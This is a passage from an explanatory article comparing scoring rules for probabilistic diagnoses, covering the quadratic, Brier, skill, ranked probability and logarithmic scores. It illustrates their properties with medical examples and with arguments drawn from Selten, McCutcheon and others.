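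Comparing scores from studies that used different lists is therefore risky. The same problem can arise within one study. In the rheumatology study, an even spread would earn 0.20 on the shortest list, which had 5 diagnoses, and 0.06 on the longest, which had 18. A score of 0.15 would be worse than an even spread on the shortest list but better than one on the longest.

A diagnosis that is given zero probability and proves wrong does not affect the score, because the square of its probability is zero and adds nothing to the concentration. Adding diseases that everyone has already excluded, such as an ectopic pregnancy in a male patient, therefore does not change the raw score. Greenberg lists this property among the four requirements from which Selten derived the quadratic rule.

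### Setting ignorance to zero

A change of scale can put the zero where users expect it. Bickel asks for a linear transformation, a + bQ, that gives 0 to an even spread and 1 to certainty in the truth. The two conditions are a + b/n = 0 and a + b = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives b = n/(n − 1) and a = −1/(n − 1), so

rescaled score = (nQ − 1)/(n − 1).

Since b is positive, the rescaled rule is still strictly proper. Bickel needed these two fixed points to put the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores on a common scale. Bickel couldn't fix the worst score because the logarithmic score has no lower limit. MacKay arrives at the same scale for three outcomes and calls it a skill score, on which only a positive result indicates skill. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, describes the same choice for a logarithmic score, with 0 for an even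 spread and 100 for a perfect answer. One reason it gives is that users found always-negative scores "unintuitive".

The rescaled score still has a maximum of 1, but its minimum depends on the number of diagnoses, n. Putting Q = −1 into the formula gives a minimum of −(n + 1)/(n − 1), which is −3 for two diagnoses, −1.67 for four and −1.22 for ten. On a yes-or-no question, a fully confident error therefore loses three times as many points as a fully confident correct answer gains.

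On this scale, the cancer model scores 0.65, and stating the recorded frequencies scores 0.09. In the triage study by You, Zhou and colleagues, the leading model's squared error of 0.610 over four actions becomes a score of 0.19, about a fifth of the way from an even spread (0) to perfect answers (1).

For two diagnoses, the rescaled score is positive exactly when the correct one was given a probability above one half, as Greenberg's users expected. For longer lists, a wrong first choice can still earn a positive score, and the cancer model scored 0.33 after rescaling for the stage III patient it called IIA. Greenberg avoided this by asking users for one answer and the probability that it was right, then subtracting what a random guess would have earned, using different amounts for right and wrong answers. The sign of the score then always shows whether the answer was right. But this score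 ignores how the user would have divided the remaining probability among the other diagnoses, and showing that division is much of the purpose of listing them.

Adding impossible diagnoses to the list also changes the rescaled score, though not the raw one, because n appears in the rescaling formula. The assessor's raw score of 0.78 for appendicitis becomes 0.71 on a list of four. Adding six diseases that nobody thinks possible raises the rescaled score to 0.76, even though the assessor's opinion hasn't changed. Anyone who publishes rescaled scores should therefore say how many diagnoses were on the list and who chose them.

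When some diagnoses are much more common than others, an even spread is a weak baseline, and a forecast based on their usual frequencies would be a stronger one. MacKay warns against dividing by that forecast's score on the same cases, because the divisor would then depend on which diagnoses turned up and the result would no longer be proper. An even spread avoids this problem because its score is 1/n whatever the answer.

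## How it relates to the Brier score

Subtracting either the quadratic score or Brier's original score from 1 gives the other, so the two carry the same information. Writers cause confusion by using the name "Brier score" for several quantities on different scales, often without saying which one they mean.

### One name, several scales

Brier's original score, B, is the squared distance from the truth, so

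B = 1 − Q.

It runs from 0 to 2. Medical papers often deal with a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a tumour is malignant, and square only the error of the probability given to "yes". This binary Brier score, b, runs from 0 to 1. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, so the two errors are always the same size. B counts both of them and b counts one. With two outcomes, then, B = 2b and

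b = (1 − Q)/2.

| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Q (higher is better) | B (lower is better) | b (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain and right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifty-fifty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Certain and wrong | -1 | 2 | 1 |

The names don't reliably identify the scale. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the software package scoringrules, gives both formulas as the Brier score, notes the factor of 2 between them, and says the binary one is often called the quadratic score. In a 2004 version of their paper, Gneiting and Raftery use "Brier score or quadratic score" for 2p_k − 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which equals −B and runs from −2 to 0. A medical paper, *Risk prediction for individual patients*, calls b the "Brier Index".

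Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that estimate the risk of malignancy, both tested on the same patients. The first has a reported Brier score of 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale, and the second has a score of 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale. The first program is better, because its b is only 0.15, but a hospital that overlooks the difference in scales would choose the second. It might also compare 0.30 with 0.25, the score for always answering 50% on the 0-to-1 scale, and wrongly conclude that the first program does worse than that.

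B = 1 − Q holds for any number of diagnoses, and for averages as well as single cases. The triage model with an average squared error of 0.610 over four actions therefore has an average quadratic score of 0.39. The formula for b holds only when there are exactly two outcomes. When the patient in the running example has appendicitis, B is 0.22 and half of that is 0.11, but the squared error on appendicitis alone is 0.4² = 0.16. The squared errors in the mouth-lesion study are also for a single diagnosis, so they can't be converted to quadratic scores without the other probabilities in each list.

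A more serious mistake is to square only the error on the correct diagnosis when the list has three or more, which makes the penalty (1 − p_k)². With two diagnoses, this penalty equals b and is strictly proper. With four, an assessor who believes 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 expects a penalty of 0.386 for reporting honestly and 0.35 for stating 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The formula leaves out the errors on the wrong diagnoses, which are needed on a longer list to keep the assessor from exaggerating.

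### What a change of scale can alter

Toda showed that a strictly proper rule remains strictly proper after a linear change of scale. This is because multiplying every score by a positive number c and adding a constant a changes the expected score of any statement from E to a + cE, so the same statement still has the highest expected score. Averages change in the same way, so assessors keep their ranking. With a negative multiplier, as in B = 1 − Q, the order reverses, and the best score becomes the lowest. The size of the multiplier also scales the gaps between assessors, so a lead of 0.06 in average Q is 0.06 in B but 0.03 in b.

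This argument holds only if a and c are the same for every case. The rescaling that gives an even spread a score of 0 multiplies Q by n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two diagnoses and 1.11 for ten. If a study includes lists of different lengths, rescaling each case by its own n gives the shorter lists more weight and can reverse the ranking.

Suppose two assessors each diagnose two patients, one with two possible diagnoses and the other with ten. The first assessor gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.8 for the patient with two possibilities and 0.2 for the patient with ten. The second assessor gives it 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. Both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other diagnoses.

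| | Q, two diagnoses | Q, ten diagnoses | Average Q | Average after rescaling each case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First assessor | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Second assessor | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The second assessor does better on raw scores and the first on rescaled ones. Under both, assessors still get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities, because n, the number of diagnoses listed, is known before the correct diagnosis is. The two methods weight patients differently, and a study should choose between them before anyone sees the results. In the rheumatology study, with lists of 5 to 18 diagnoses, the multipliers would run from 1.25 down to 1.06, so rescaling could reverse the ranking of two assessors only if their average scores were fairly close.

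### Skill compared with the base rates

The Brier skill score measures how much of a reference forecast's error an assessor removes:

skill = 1 − B/B_ref.

B is the assessor's average and B_ref is the reference's. A perfect assessor gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The usual reference assigns every patient the base rates, meaning how often each diagnosis occurs. If those frequencies come from the cases being scored, B_ref is 1 minus the sum of their squares. Using b throughout gives the same result because the factor of 2 cancels.

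Brier's ten rain forecasts had a B of 0.19. Always stating the sample's rain frequency of 0.3 would have given a B of 0.42, so the forecasts' skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. The oesophageal cancer model had a B of 0.29, against 0.76 for always stating the recorded stage frequencies, so its skill is about 0.62.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis with base rate f, the reference has an average b of f(1 − f), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the disease and 0.09 when a tenth do. A model that is certain and wrong every time scores 1, so *Risk prediction for individual patients* is incorrect in calling f(1 − f) the "maximum (i.e. worst) score".

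A good model can still have a skill near 0. Linard Hoessly's *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* compares three populations in which half the people have the disease. In the first, everyone's risk is 0.5. In the second, the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in the third, each person's risk is either 0 or 1. A flawless model, which gives each person's true probability, has an expected b of 0.25, about 0.17 and 0 respectively. Its skill against a reference of 0.25 is therefore 0, 0.33 and 1. Dividing by the base-rate score adjusts for how common a disease is, but not for how predictable it is.

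Not all uninformed forecasts have a skill of 0. An even spread over the six cancer stages, for example, would have a skill of about -0.10. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no strictly proper score can give all uninformed forecasts the same expected score if it averages separate scores for each case. Someone who can't tell patients apart should state the base rate for all of them, so a strictly proper score has to penalise any other constant answer.

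### When the base rates come from the same patients

The skill score also has the defect that MacKay warned about. It is no longer proper when the reference depends on the outcomes being forecast, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973. The outcomes affect both B and B_ref, while the assessor's statements affect only B, so an error lowers the skill score less when the outcomes make B_ref large.

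Suppose ten patients face a yes-or-no diagnosis and one of the first nine had the disease. The assessor believes the tenth has it with probability 0.5. If so, the sample's base rate will be 0.2 and the reference score, in b, will be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If not, the base rate will be 0.1 and the reference 0.09. Errors are cheaper in the first case, so it pays to risk a larger error there by understating the probability. Setting the slope of the expected skill to zero gives

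stated odds = believed odds × 0.09/0.16,

and the best statement is 0.36 instead of 0.5.

The expected gain from misreporting shrinks quickly as the number of patients grows, from 0.017 with ten patients to about 0.00005 with a hundred. With 10 cases among the first 99 patients, the best probability to state for the hundredth is 0.48, and with 100 cases among the first 999, the best for the thousandth is 0.498. Murphy found that a skill score calculated for a whole collection of forecasts generally encourages only modest hedging, and is approximately strictly proper for about 100 or more forecasts.

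Calculating skill separately for each forecast can encourage assessors to state probabilities much further from what they believe. Suppose a grader divides each patient's squared error by the squared error that forecasting a base rate of 0.1 would have given for that patient. The divisor is 0.81 if the patient has the disease and 0.01 if not. An assessor who believes the probability is 0.5 then minimizes the expected ratio by stating about 0.01, however many patients there are.

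The grader can remove the problem from the collective score by taking the base rates from other data and fixing B_ref in advance, as Jolliffe and Stephenson explain. But the forecaster then scores worse if the sample is harder to forecast than those base rates imply. In Brier's example, a long-run rain frequency of 0.2 would fix B_ref at 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32 and cut the skill from 0.55 to 0.41, because the sample was rainier than the long-run frequency and so harder to forecast.

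Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, list the skill score as strictly proper, under the name "scaled Brier score". Gneiting and Raftery call such scores "generally improper" and reject a 2004 claim to the contrary. Gneiting and Raftery are right about the mathematics, but the difference hardly matters in the medical paper's example of 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of them malignant. The base rate is close to one half, where f(1 − f) is nearly flat, so an assessor who believed 0.5 for the last woman would get the best expected skill score by stating a probability within 0.0001 of that belief. Two models tested on the same patients also share the same B_ref, so the skill score always ranks them as the Brier score does.

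### Ordered stages and the ranked probability score

Neither Q nor B depends on how close the wrong diagnoses are to the right one. That is reasonable for appendicitis and kidney stones, but less so for stages of a disease. If a patient has stage III cancer, a doctor who was certain of stage I gets the same Q score, -1, as one who was certain of stage II.

The ranked probability score deals with this by applying squared error to cumulative probabilities, as Tippett (2008), in *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"*, defines it. For each stage j, let P_j be the total probability stated for stages up to and including j, and let O_j be 1 if the true stage is among them and 0 if it isn't. Then

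RPS = (P_1 − O_1)² + (P_2 − O_2)² + … + (P_n − O_n)².

Each term except the last is a binary Brier score for a question such as "is it stage II or earlier?" The last term is always zero, so the score runs from 0 to n − 1, and lower is better. Reporting honest probabilities minimises the expected value of every term, which makes the whole score strictly proper.

The table gives the scores for four statements about a patient with stage III disease on a three-stage scale. The first two rows adapt an example from scoringrules.

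| Stated for stages I, II, III | Q (higher is better) | RPS (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | -1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | -1 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The two scores rank the last two rows in opposite order. Q is better for the statement with 0.4 on the correct stage, while the ranked score is better for the one that put the remaining probability on the neighbouring stage. If stages II and III call for similar treatment, the ranked score's order is more sensible. If the main decision is whether to operate, and surgeons operate on stages I and II but not III, then mistaking stage III for stage II is as bad as mistaking it for stage I, and the ranked score rewards a closeness that doesn't help the patient. The ranked score also treats every step between neighbouring stages as equally important, unless the grader adds weights. It is suitable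 only for categories with a real order. On the list for abdominal pain, moving the kidney stone above the gallbladder could change the score even if the doctor's opinion stayed the same.

### Which version people report now

Recent medical guidance uses the 0-to-1 version. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, including b and its scaled form. They consider both useful for comparing models on the same data, but find that their values have "no intuitive interpretation". Neither is among the four items they call essential: a measure of discrimination, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the stated probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Hoessly's January 2026 article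 also uses b.

AI benchmarks are less uniform. The triage study by You and colleagues reports the original 0-to-2 version. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and mentions the benchmark ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup tournament. Comparing a result from any such contest with a medical one requires knowing which version of the Brier score each uses. For yes-or-no questions, the version is b if always answering 50% scores 0.25, and B if it scores 0.5.

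## Comparison with the logarithmic score

The main rival to the quadratic score ignores everything on an assessor's list except the probability of the correct diagnosis. The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the natural logarithm of that probability:

L(p, k) = ln p_k

An assessor who gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 1 scores 0, and any lower probability scores below 0. A probability of 0.6 scores -0.51, 0.1 scores -2.30 and 0.001 scores -6.91. The score has no lower limit, and a probability of 0 scores minus infinity. Some writers reverse the sign to turn the score into a penalty. Others use logarithms to base 2, which multiplies every score by about 1.44 and gives a result in bits.

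This rule is strictly proper too. If r is the true distribution and the assessor states p, the expected score loss is

r_1 ln(r_1/p_1) + r_2 ln(r_2/p_2) + … + r_n ln(r_n/p_n).

Statisticians call this the relative entropy of r with respect to p, or the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014). It is zero when p equals r and positive otherwise. The proof uses the fact that ln x < x − 1 for every positive x except 1, where the two are equal. Misreporting changes the expected score by the sum of the terms r_i ln(p_i/r_i). Replacing each logarithm with p_i/r_i − 1 gives a larger sum, which is at most (p_1 + … + p_n) − (r_1 + … + r_n) = 0.

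The table gives the losses for the assessor who believes 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Stated probabilities | Expected loss, quadratic | Expected loss, logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.22 | infinite |

The two columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. Both rules put the five statements in the same order, but the quadratic rule penalizes false certainty four times as much as the 0.8 statement, while the logarithmic rule penalizes it infinitely more.

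### Whether the wrong diagnoses should count

Suppose assessor A gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, assessor B gives them 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and the first diagnosis is correct. Q is 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 for A and 1.1 − 0.37 = 0.73 for B, so B scores higher. The logarithmic score ranks A higher, with -0.51 for A and -0.60 for B. B does better under Q despite putting less probability on the correct diagnosis, because squaring penalizes A's single error of 0.4 more than B's three errors of 0.15.

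Which ranking is better depends on how the clinic uses the list. If doctors start treatment for any disease above 30%, A's list leads them to treat a disease the patient doesn't have, and B's doesn't. If they order a test for any disease above 10%, A's list leads to one unnecessary test and B's to three. So the probabilities on wrong diagnoses can matter a good deal, but squaring them only roughly measures how much.

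*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) gives the usual objection to the logarithmic score, that it ignores the probabilities of events that did not happen. Ignoring them also has a practical advantage because, as Bickel points out, a simple chart can show assessors the score for every possible probability on the correct answer. With three or more diagnoses, no such chart exists for Q unless the assessor must divide the remaining probability among the incorrect diagnoses in a fixed way.

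*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) makes a stronger complaint. The quadratic rule can give the better score to a forecast that put less probability on what happened, with no limit on how many times less. That forecast may even have given it zero probability. With four diagnoses, an assessor who gives the correct one 0.18 and a single wrong one 0.82 scores -0.34. Another who gives the correct one zero and each of the other three one third scores slightly better, at -0.33. It is hard to think of a clinical use for which the second forecast was better.

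Du also finds differences in logarithmic scores easier to interpret. If one program averages 1 bit more than another, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct diagnoses is twice as high. Du argues that a difference in average Q is harder to interpret because it refers to true probabilities, which nobody observes.

### Why only the logarithm can ignore them

A scoring rule is local if the score depends only on p_k, the probability given to the correct diagnosis. If a local rule is strictly proper and treats all diagnoses alike, and there are three or more diagnoses, the score must be a constant plus a positive multiple of ln p_k. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this for differentiable rules in 1966, and *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits the general result to Bernardo in 1979.

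McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof for smooth rules. Let f(p_k) be the score. With three diagnoses, the expected score is

r_1 f(p_1) + r_2 f(p_2) + r_3 f(p_3).

If honest reporting maximizes the expected score, an assessor who has stated r cannot gain by moving a small amount of probability from diagnosis 3 to diagnosis 1. The expected gain on diagnosis 1 is r_1 f′(r_1) per unit moved, where f′ is the slope of f, and it must equal the expected loss on diagnosis 3, r_3 f′(r_3). The same holds for every pair of diagnoses and every possible list of beliefs, so x f′(x) equals a constant c for all x between 0 and 1. The slope is therefore c/x, so f(x) must be c ln x plus a constant.

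The proof fails with two diagnoses, because r_2 is always 1 − r_1. Honesty then requires only that r f′(r) equal (1 − r) f′(1 − r), and many functions satisfy this. One is 1 − 2(1 − x)², the quadratic score for a yes-or-no question. Its slope is 4(1 − x), so both sides equal 4r(1 − r). Q is therefore local for two diagnoses, and the dispute over wrong diagnoses arises only with three or more.

The 1966 proof did not rule out a local rule with jumps or corners. McCutcheon shows that if a higher probability on the truth always improves the score, any strictly proper local rule for three or more outcomes must be smooth. With two outcomes, the rule need not be smooth, and the paper gives a strictly proper example that jumps at probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

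(Mathematicians have also studied weaker kinds of locality, in which the score may depend on the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes as well. Waghmare and Ziegel review several such rules for continuous quantities.)

### The case for scoring by the evidence

McCutcheon argues that a rule ought to be local, which the theorem doesn't establish, and starts from a guessing game. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so ten questions find it. Each answer doubles the probability of the actual number, which is a gain of one bit. Similarly, a doctor who gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.25 learns two bits when the biopsy comes back, and one who gave it 0.5 learns one. The logarithmic penalty is the amount left to learn, which on this view is small for a good assessor.

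A second argument for the logarithmic score comes from statistics. Suppose a hospital thinks that one of two programs states the true probabilities, and that each is equally likely to be the one that does. By Bayes's rule, each new patient multiplies the odds between the programs by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that patient's diagnosis. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and its logarithm is the difference between the programs' logarithmic scores. If one program states A's list and the other B's for each of ten patients, and all ten have the first diagnosis, the odds in favour of A become (0.6/0.55)^10, or about 2.4 to 1. Under Q, however, B does better by 0.05 on every patient. Bickel, citing Winkler, notes that only the logarithmic score is consistent with using Bayes factors to reweight experts. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting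 a statistical model, also amounts to choosing the model with the best logarithmic score.

But the two rules measure different things here. All ten patients had the first diagnosis, which suggests that its true probability is close to 1. A's list is more likely than B's to be exactly right, but B's is closer to certainty, with a squared distance of 0.27 against A's 0.32. Hospitals normally know that neither program is exactly right, and the Bayes factor is then a weaker reason to prefer A. McCutcheon replies to this objection that a score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so a rule justified where either forecast might be true must also apply where neither is. That reply works only if the same rule has to be used for every purpose.

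The third argument, which is harder to answer, is that Q can penalise someone for an opinion that nothing has tested. Suppose someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both may be biased. Amy gives probability 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails with a six and 0.2 to tails without a six. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, so they disagree only about the die. The coin lands heads and nobody rolls the die, yet Q is 0.86 for Amy and 0.865 for Beatrice. The same can happen when two doctors agree on the probability of appendicitis but disagree about what else the patient might have, and the patient turns out to have appendicitis.

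Under the quadratic rule, the better assessor still scores higher in the long run, although irrelevant variation in the scores looks unfair for a single patient. If Amy is right about the die, she loses 0.005 to Beatrice on every toss that lands heads and 0.105 whenever the die shows a six, but gains 0.095 on every other roll. Over many rounds, she gains an average of 0.005 per round on Beatrice.

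Joyce, whose argument about accuracy Norton criticised, defended a principle that favours Q. He held that if two different lists are equally inaccurate, the list halfway between them should be more accurate than either. Beatrice's list is halfway between Amy's and its mirror image (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), so after heads it should score better than both. Joyce reasoned that a random nudge to someone's probabilities should count as a harm if it is as likely to move them away from the truth as towards it. McCutcheon accepts this for a nudge to the probability of what happened, but not for one that only shifts probability between two wrong answers. This distinction seems right if accuracy is all that matters, though a clinic may care which wrong answer the doctor took seriously.

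A practical argument concerns patients who may have several conditions at once. Suppose a patient has two unrelated conditions. One doctor gave each a probability of 1/2, and another gave them 1/3 and 4/5. These numbers come from McCutcheon, whose example is rain in New York and Tokyo. A grader can score each condition separately or score a single forecast over the four combinations of present and absent.

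| Method of grading | Doctor who said 1/2 and 1/2 | Doctor who said 1/3 and 4/5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared errors, two separate questions (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Squared errors, one list of four combinations (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score, either way (higher is better) | -1.39 | -1.32 |

Under squared error, which doctor scores better depends on whether the grader's form treats two conditions separately or jointly. The logarithmic score gives the same total either way, because the probability of both conditions is a product and the logarithm of a product is a sum. For the same reason, when doctors state probabilities in stages, each after seeing the last result, the logarithmic score for the whole sequence can be calculated from only the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred. The quadratic score for the whole sequence requires a probability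 for every path the patient might have taken.

### Small probabilities and rare diseases

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most over diseases that the assessor thought very unlikely. The table gives scores for an assessor who put all the remaining probability on one wrong diagnosis.

| Probability on the correct diagnosis | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | -0.62 | -2.30 |
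| 0.01 | -0.9602 | -4.61 |
| 0.0001 | -0.9996 | -9.21 |
| 0 | -1 | minus infinity |

Lowering the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.0001 worsens the score by about 0.04 under Q and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. For many diseases, Q's small penalty is harmless because doctors would do nothing at either probability. But a 1% chance of a tear in the aorta may justify a scan when a 0.01% chance doesn't, and the patient's survival could depend on having that scan.

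Consider a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a study of 10,000 patients of whom 10 have it. One program always states a probability of 0.001. Another always states 0.000001, so in practice it never warns anyone. The second program's total quadratic score is only 0.02 points lower, out of nearly 10,000, so a hospital that looked only at average Q would see almost no difference between the programs. Their total logarithmic scores are much further apart, at -79 for the first and -138 for the second.

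The quadratic rule can favour a program that gives a rare disease a probability of zero over one that gives it a small probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares the two rules at a true probability of 0.001, close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Under squared error, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.002, because zero is nearer to 0.001. If a disease has that true probability, a program that gives it 0.003 does worse on average than one that gives it zero. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero has an expected score of minus infinity. Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an alarm system, and squared error where it is less dangerous.

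Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't add evidence, however. Serafini and colleagues also calculate how many earthquakes are needed to choose between two forecasts for 10,000 areas on a map, one giving each area a probability of 0.001 and the other a third of that. Under either rule, the confidence interval favours 0.001 only if more than 12 earthquakes occur, although 10 are expected if that forecast is correct. A study with one or two cases of a rare disease can't settle who estimates its probability better, whichever rule the researchers use.

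Reinhard Selten considered the logarithmic score far too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. In 1998 he called a rule hypersensitive if two lists of probabilities can be arbitrarily close together while the expected loss from stating one when the other is true is arbitrarily large. The logarithmic score fits this definition. If a disease has a true probability of 0.01 and a program states 10^-1000, the stated list is only about 0.014 from the true one in Euclidean distance, but the average loss is about 23 points per patient. Selten worried that in practice people seldom have a good reason to say 10^-5 instead of 10^-10, yet that choice could decide a comparison.

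McCutcheon replies that very unlikely outcomes occur too seldom for the choice to matter on average. If the true probability is 10^-5, stating 10^-10 lowers the expected score by only about 0.0001 per patient. This is correct over a long run of patients, but clinical studies are shorter, and Selten's worry is justified for small ones. Suppose 1 patient in a study of 100 has a disease to which one doctor gave a probability of 10^-5 and another 10^-10. That patient lowers the second doctor's average score by 0.115 relative to the first's. If the second doctor gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.6 for each of the other 99 patients, and the first doctor gave it 0.55, the second doctor would regain only 0.086 and still have the lower average.

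Zeros are a more common problem. Selten objected that the logarithmic score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible. McCutcheon finds the infinite penalty reasonable, since anyone who gave an outcome no chance would accept any bet against it and could lose without limit. He adds that an assessor can easily avoid infinity, because the penalty is only about 40 bits when an outcome given a one-in-a-trillion chance occurs. But a doctor who leaves a line blank or writes 0% usually means "not worth considering", and wouldn't accept unlimited bets against that diagnosis. In the mouth-lesion study, every disease outside a specialist's short list got zero by default, so one biopsy showing an unlisted disease would have given the specialist an average score of minus infinity.

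The logarithmic score also fails to distinguish between two specialists who each gave a probability of zero to one patient's true diagnosis. Both average minus infinity, even if one did far better on every other patient. A grader can prevent this by refusing probabilities below some minimum, such as 0.1%, which limits the worst score to -6.91. But someone has to choose the minimum, and a lower one gives the worst misses more weight in the average.

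### Selten's axioms

Selten didn't only criticise the logarithm. He also listed four requirements for a scoring rule and proved that the quadratic rule is the only one that meets them all, apart from changes of scale:

1. The order of the diagnoses on the list doesn't affect the score.
2. Adding a diagnosis with zero probability doesn't change the score.
3. The rule is strictly proper.
4. The expected score loss from stating p when r is true equals the loss from stating r when p is true. Selten called this neutrality.

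The logarithmic score meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth. The quadratic score meets the fourth because its expected loss is the squared distance between the reported and true probabilities, which stays the same if the two are swapped.

A short argument shows why nothing else will do, provided all scores are finite. Let M be the score for certainty in the correct diagnosis and W the score for certainty in a wrong one. The first requirement makes these the same for every diagnosis, and strict properness makes M larger than W. Now compare any list p with certainty in diagnosis k. If k is certain and the assessor states p, the loss is M − S(p, k). If p is true and the assessor claims certainty in k, the loss is G(p) − [p_k M + (1 − p_k)W], where G(p) is the expected score for stating p honestly. Neutrality makes the two losses equal, so

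S(p, k) = M + W + (M − W)p_k − G(p).

The score must therefore be a reward proportional to p_k, minus a charge that is the same whichever diagnosis proves correct. To find the charge, multiply both sides by p_k and add up over all the diagnoses. The left side becomes G(p). Writing C for the concentration of the list, the result is

G(p) = [M + W + (M − W)C]/2,

and putting this back into the previous formula gives

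S(p, k) = (M + W)/2 + (M − W)/2 × (2p_k − C).

The last bracket is Q. Choosing M = 1 and W = −1 gives the quadratic score itself. The second requirement keeps M and W the same for lists of different lengths. Bickel notes that Savage had already shown in 1971 that, for two outcomes, only the quadratic rule has a symmetric loss.

The choice between the two scores therefore depends on neutrality. Selten defended it by imagining that exactly one of two theories is right and nobody knows which. He thought it would be unfair for the penalty on the wrong theory to depend on which one is wrong.

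The logarithmic score violates the requirement that the expected loss from stating the wrong theory be the same whichever of the two theories is true. Suppose one theory gives a disease a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.01. If 0.5 is true, stating 0.01 loses 1.61 per patient on average, but if 0.01 is true, stating 0.5 loses only 0.64. Under the quadratic score Q, the average loss is 0.48 in both cases.

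The difference makes sense, though, because the expected logarithmic loss is also the average rate at which evidence builds up against the wrong theory. If the disease really affects half the patients, it takes about three patients on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the theory that the rate is 1%. If the disease affects 1% of patients, it takes about seven to reach the same odds against the theory that the rate is 50%. Evidence builds up faster in the first case, so a rule that measures this evidence gives a larger loss there. The logarithmic score is therefore better for finding out which theory is right in the case Selten imagined, where one of them is exactly right.

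McCutcheon argues against neutrality with an example that avoids small probabilities. Two unrelated conditions have true probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2. One doctor overstates the first as 1/2 and gets the second right. Another understates the second as 1/4 and gets the first right. Each doctor's error adds the same expected quadratic loss on the condition misjudged. But when the doctors are graded on the four combinations of the two conditions, their average squared errors are 48/64 and 49/64, so the second doctor does worse. Combining the conditions added only each doctor's correct opinion about an unrelated condition, so McCutcheon concludes that Q measures error badly. The expected logarithmic losses due to the two errors, 0.131 and 0.144, already differ on the single conditions, but they don't change when the conditions are combined.

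This is a weakness in Q, but it doesn't quite refute neutrality, because swapping either doctor's statement with the truth still gives the same loss on the list of four combinations. Q fails a separate requirement, that an unrelated question, answered correctly, should not affect the comparison. The problem never arises in a study that uses one fixed list of rival diagnoses.

### Distance from the truth

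Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, proposed a different test. A scoring rule is "effective" for some measure of distance if the expected score always falls as the stated list gets further from the true one. Q is effective for ordinary distance, because the expected score lost by stating the wrong list is that distance squared. The test matters when assessors can't state exactly what they believe, as when a form accepts only a few preset lists and a doctor has to pick the nearest.

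The logarithm fails for every measure of distance, which Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?*, proved. Three lists over three diagnoses are enough to see why:

- X: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1
- Y: 0.3, 0.1, 0.6
- Z: 0.1, 0.6, 0.3

A doctor who believes X but may state only Y or Z expects a logarithmic score of -1.46 from Y and -1.66 from Z, so for the score to reflect distance, Y would have to be nearer to X than Z is. By the same calculation, a doctor who believes Y does better with Z than with X, and one who believes Z does better with X than with Y. The distance from X to Y would then have to be shorter than that from X to Z, the distance from X to Z shorter than that from Y to Z, and the distance from Y to Z shorter than that from X to Y, which is impossible. Under Q, the three lists are equally far apart, so each doctor is indifferent between the two available lists.

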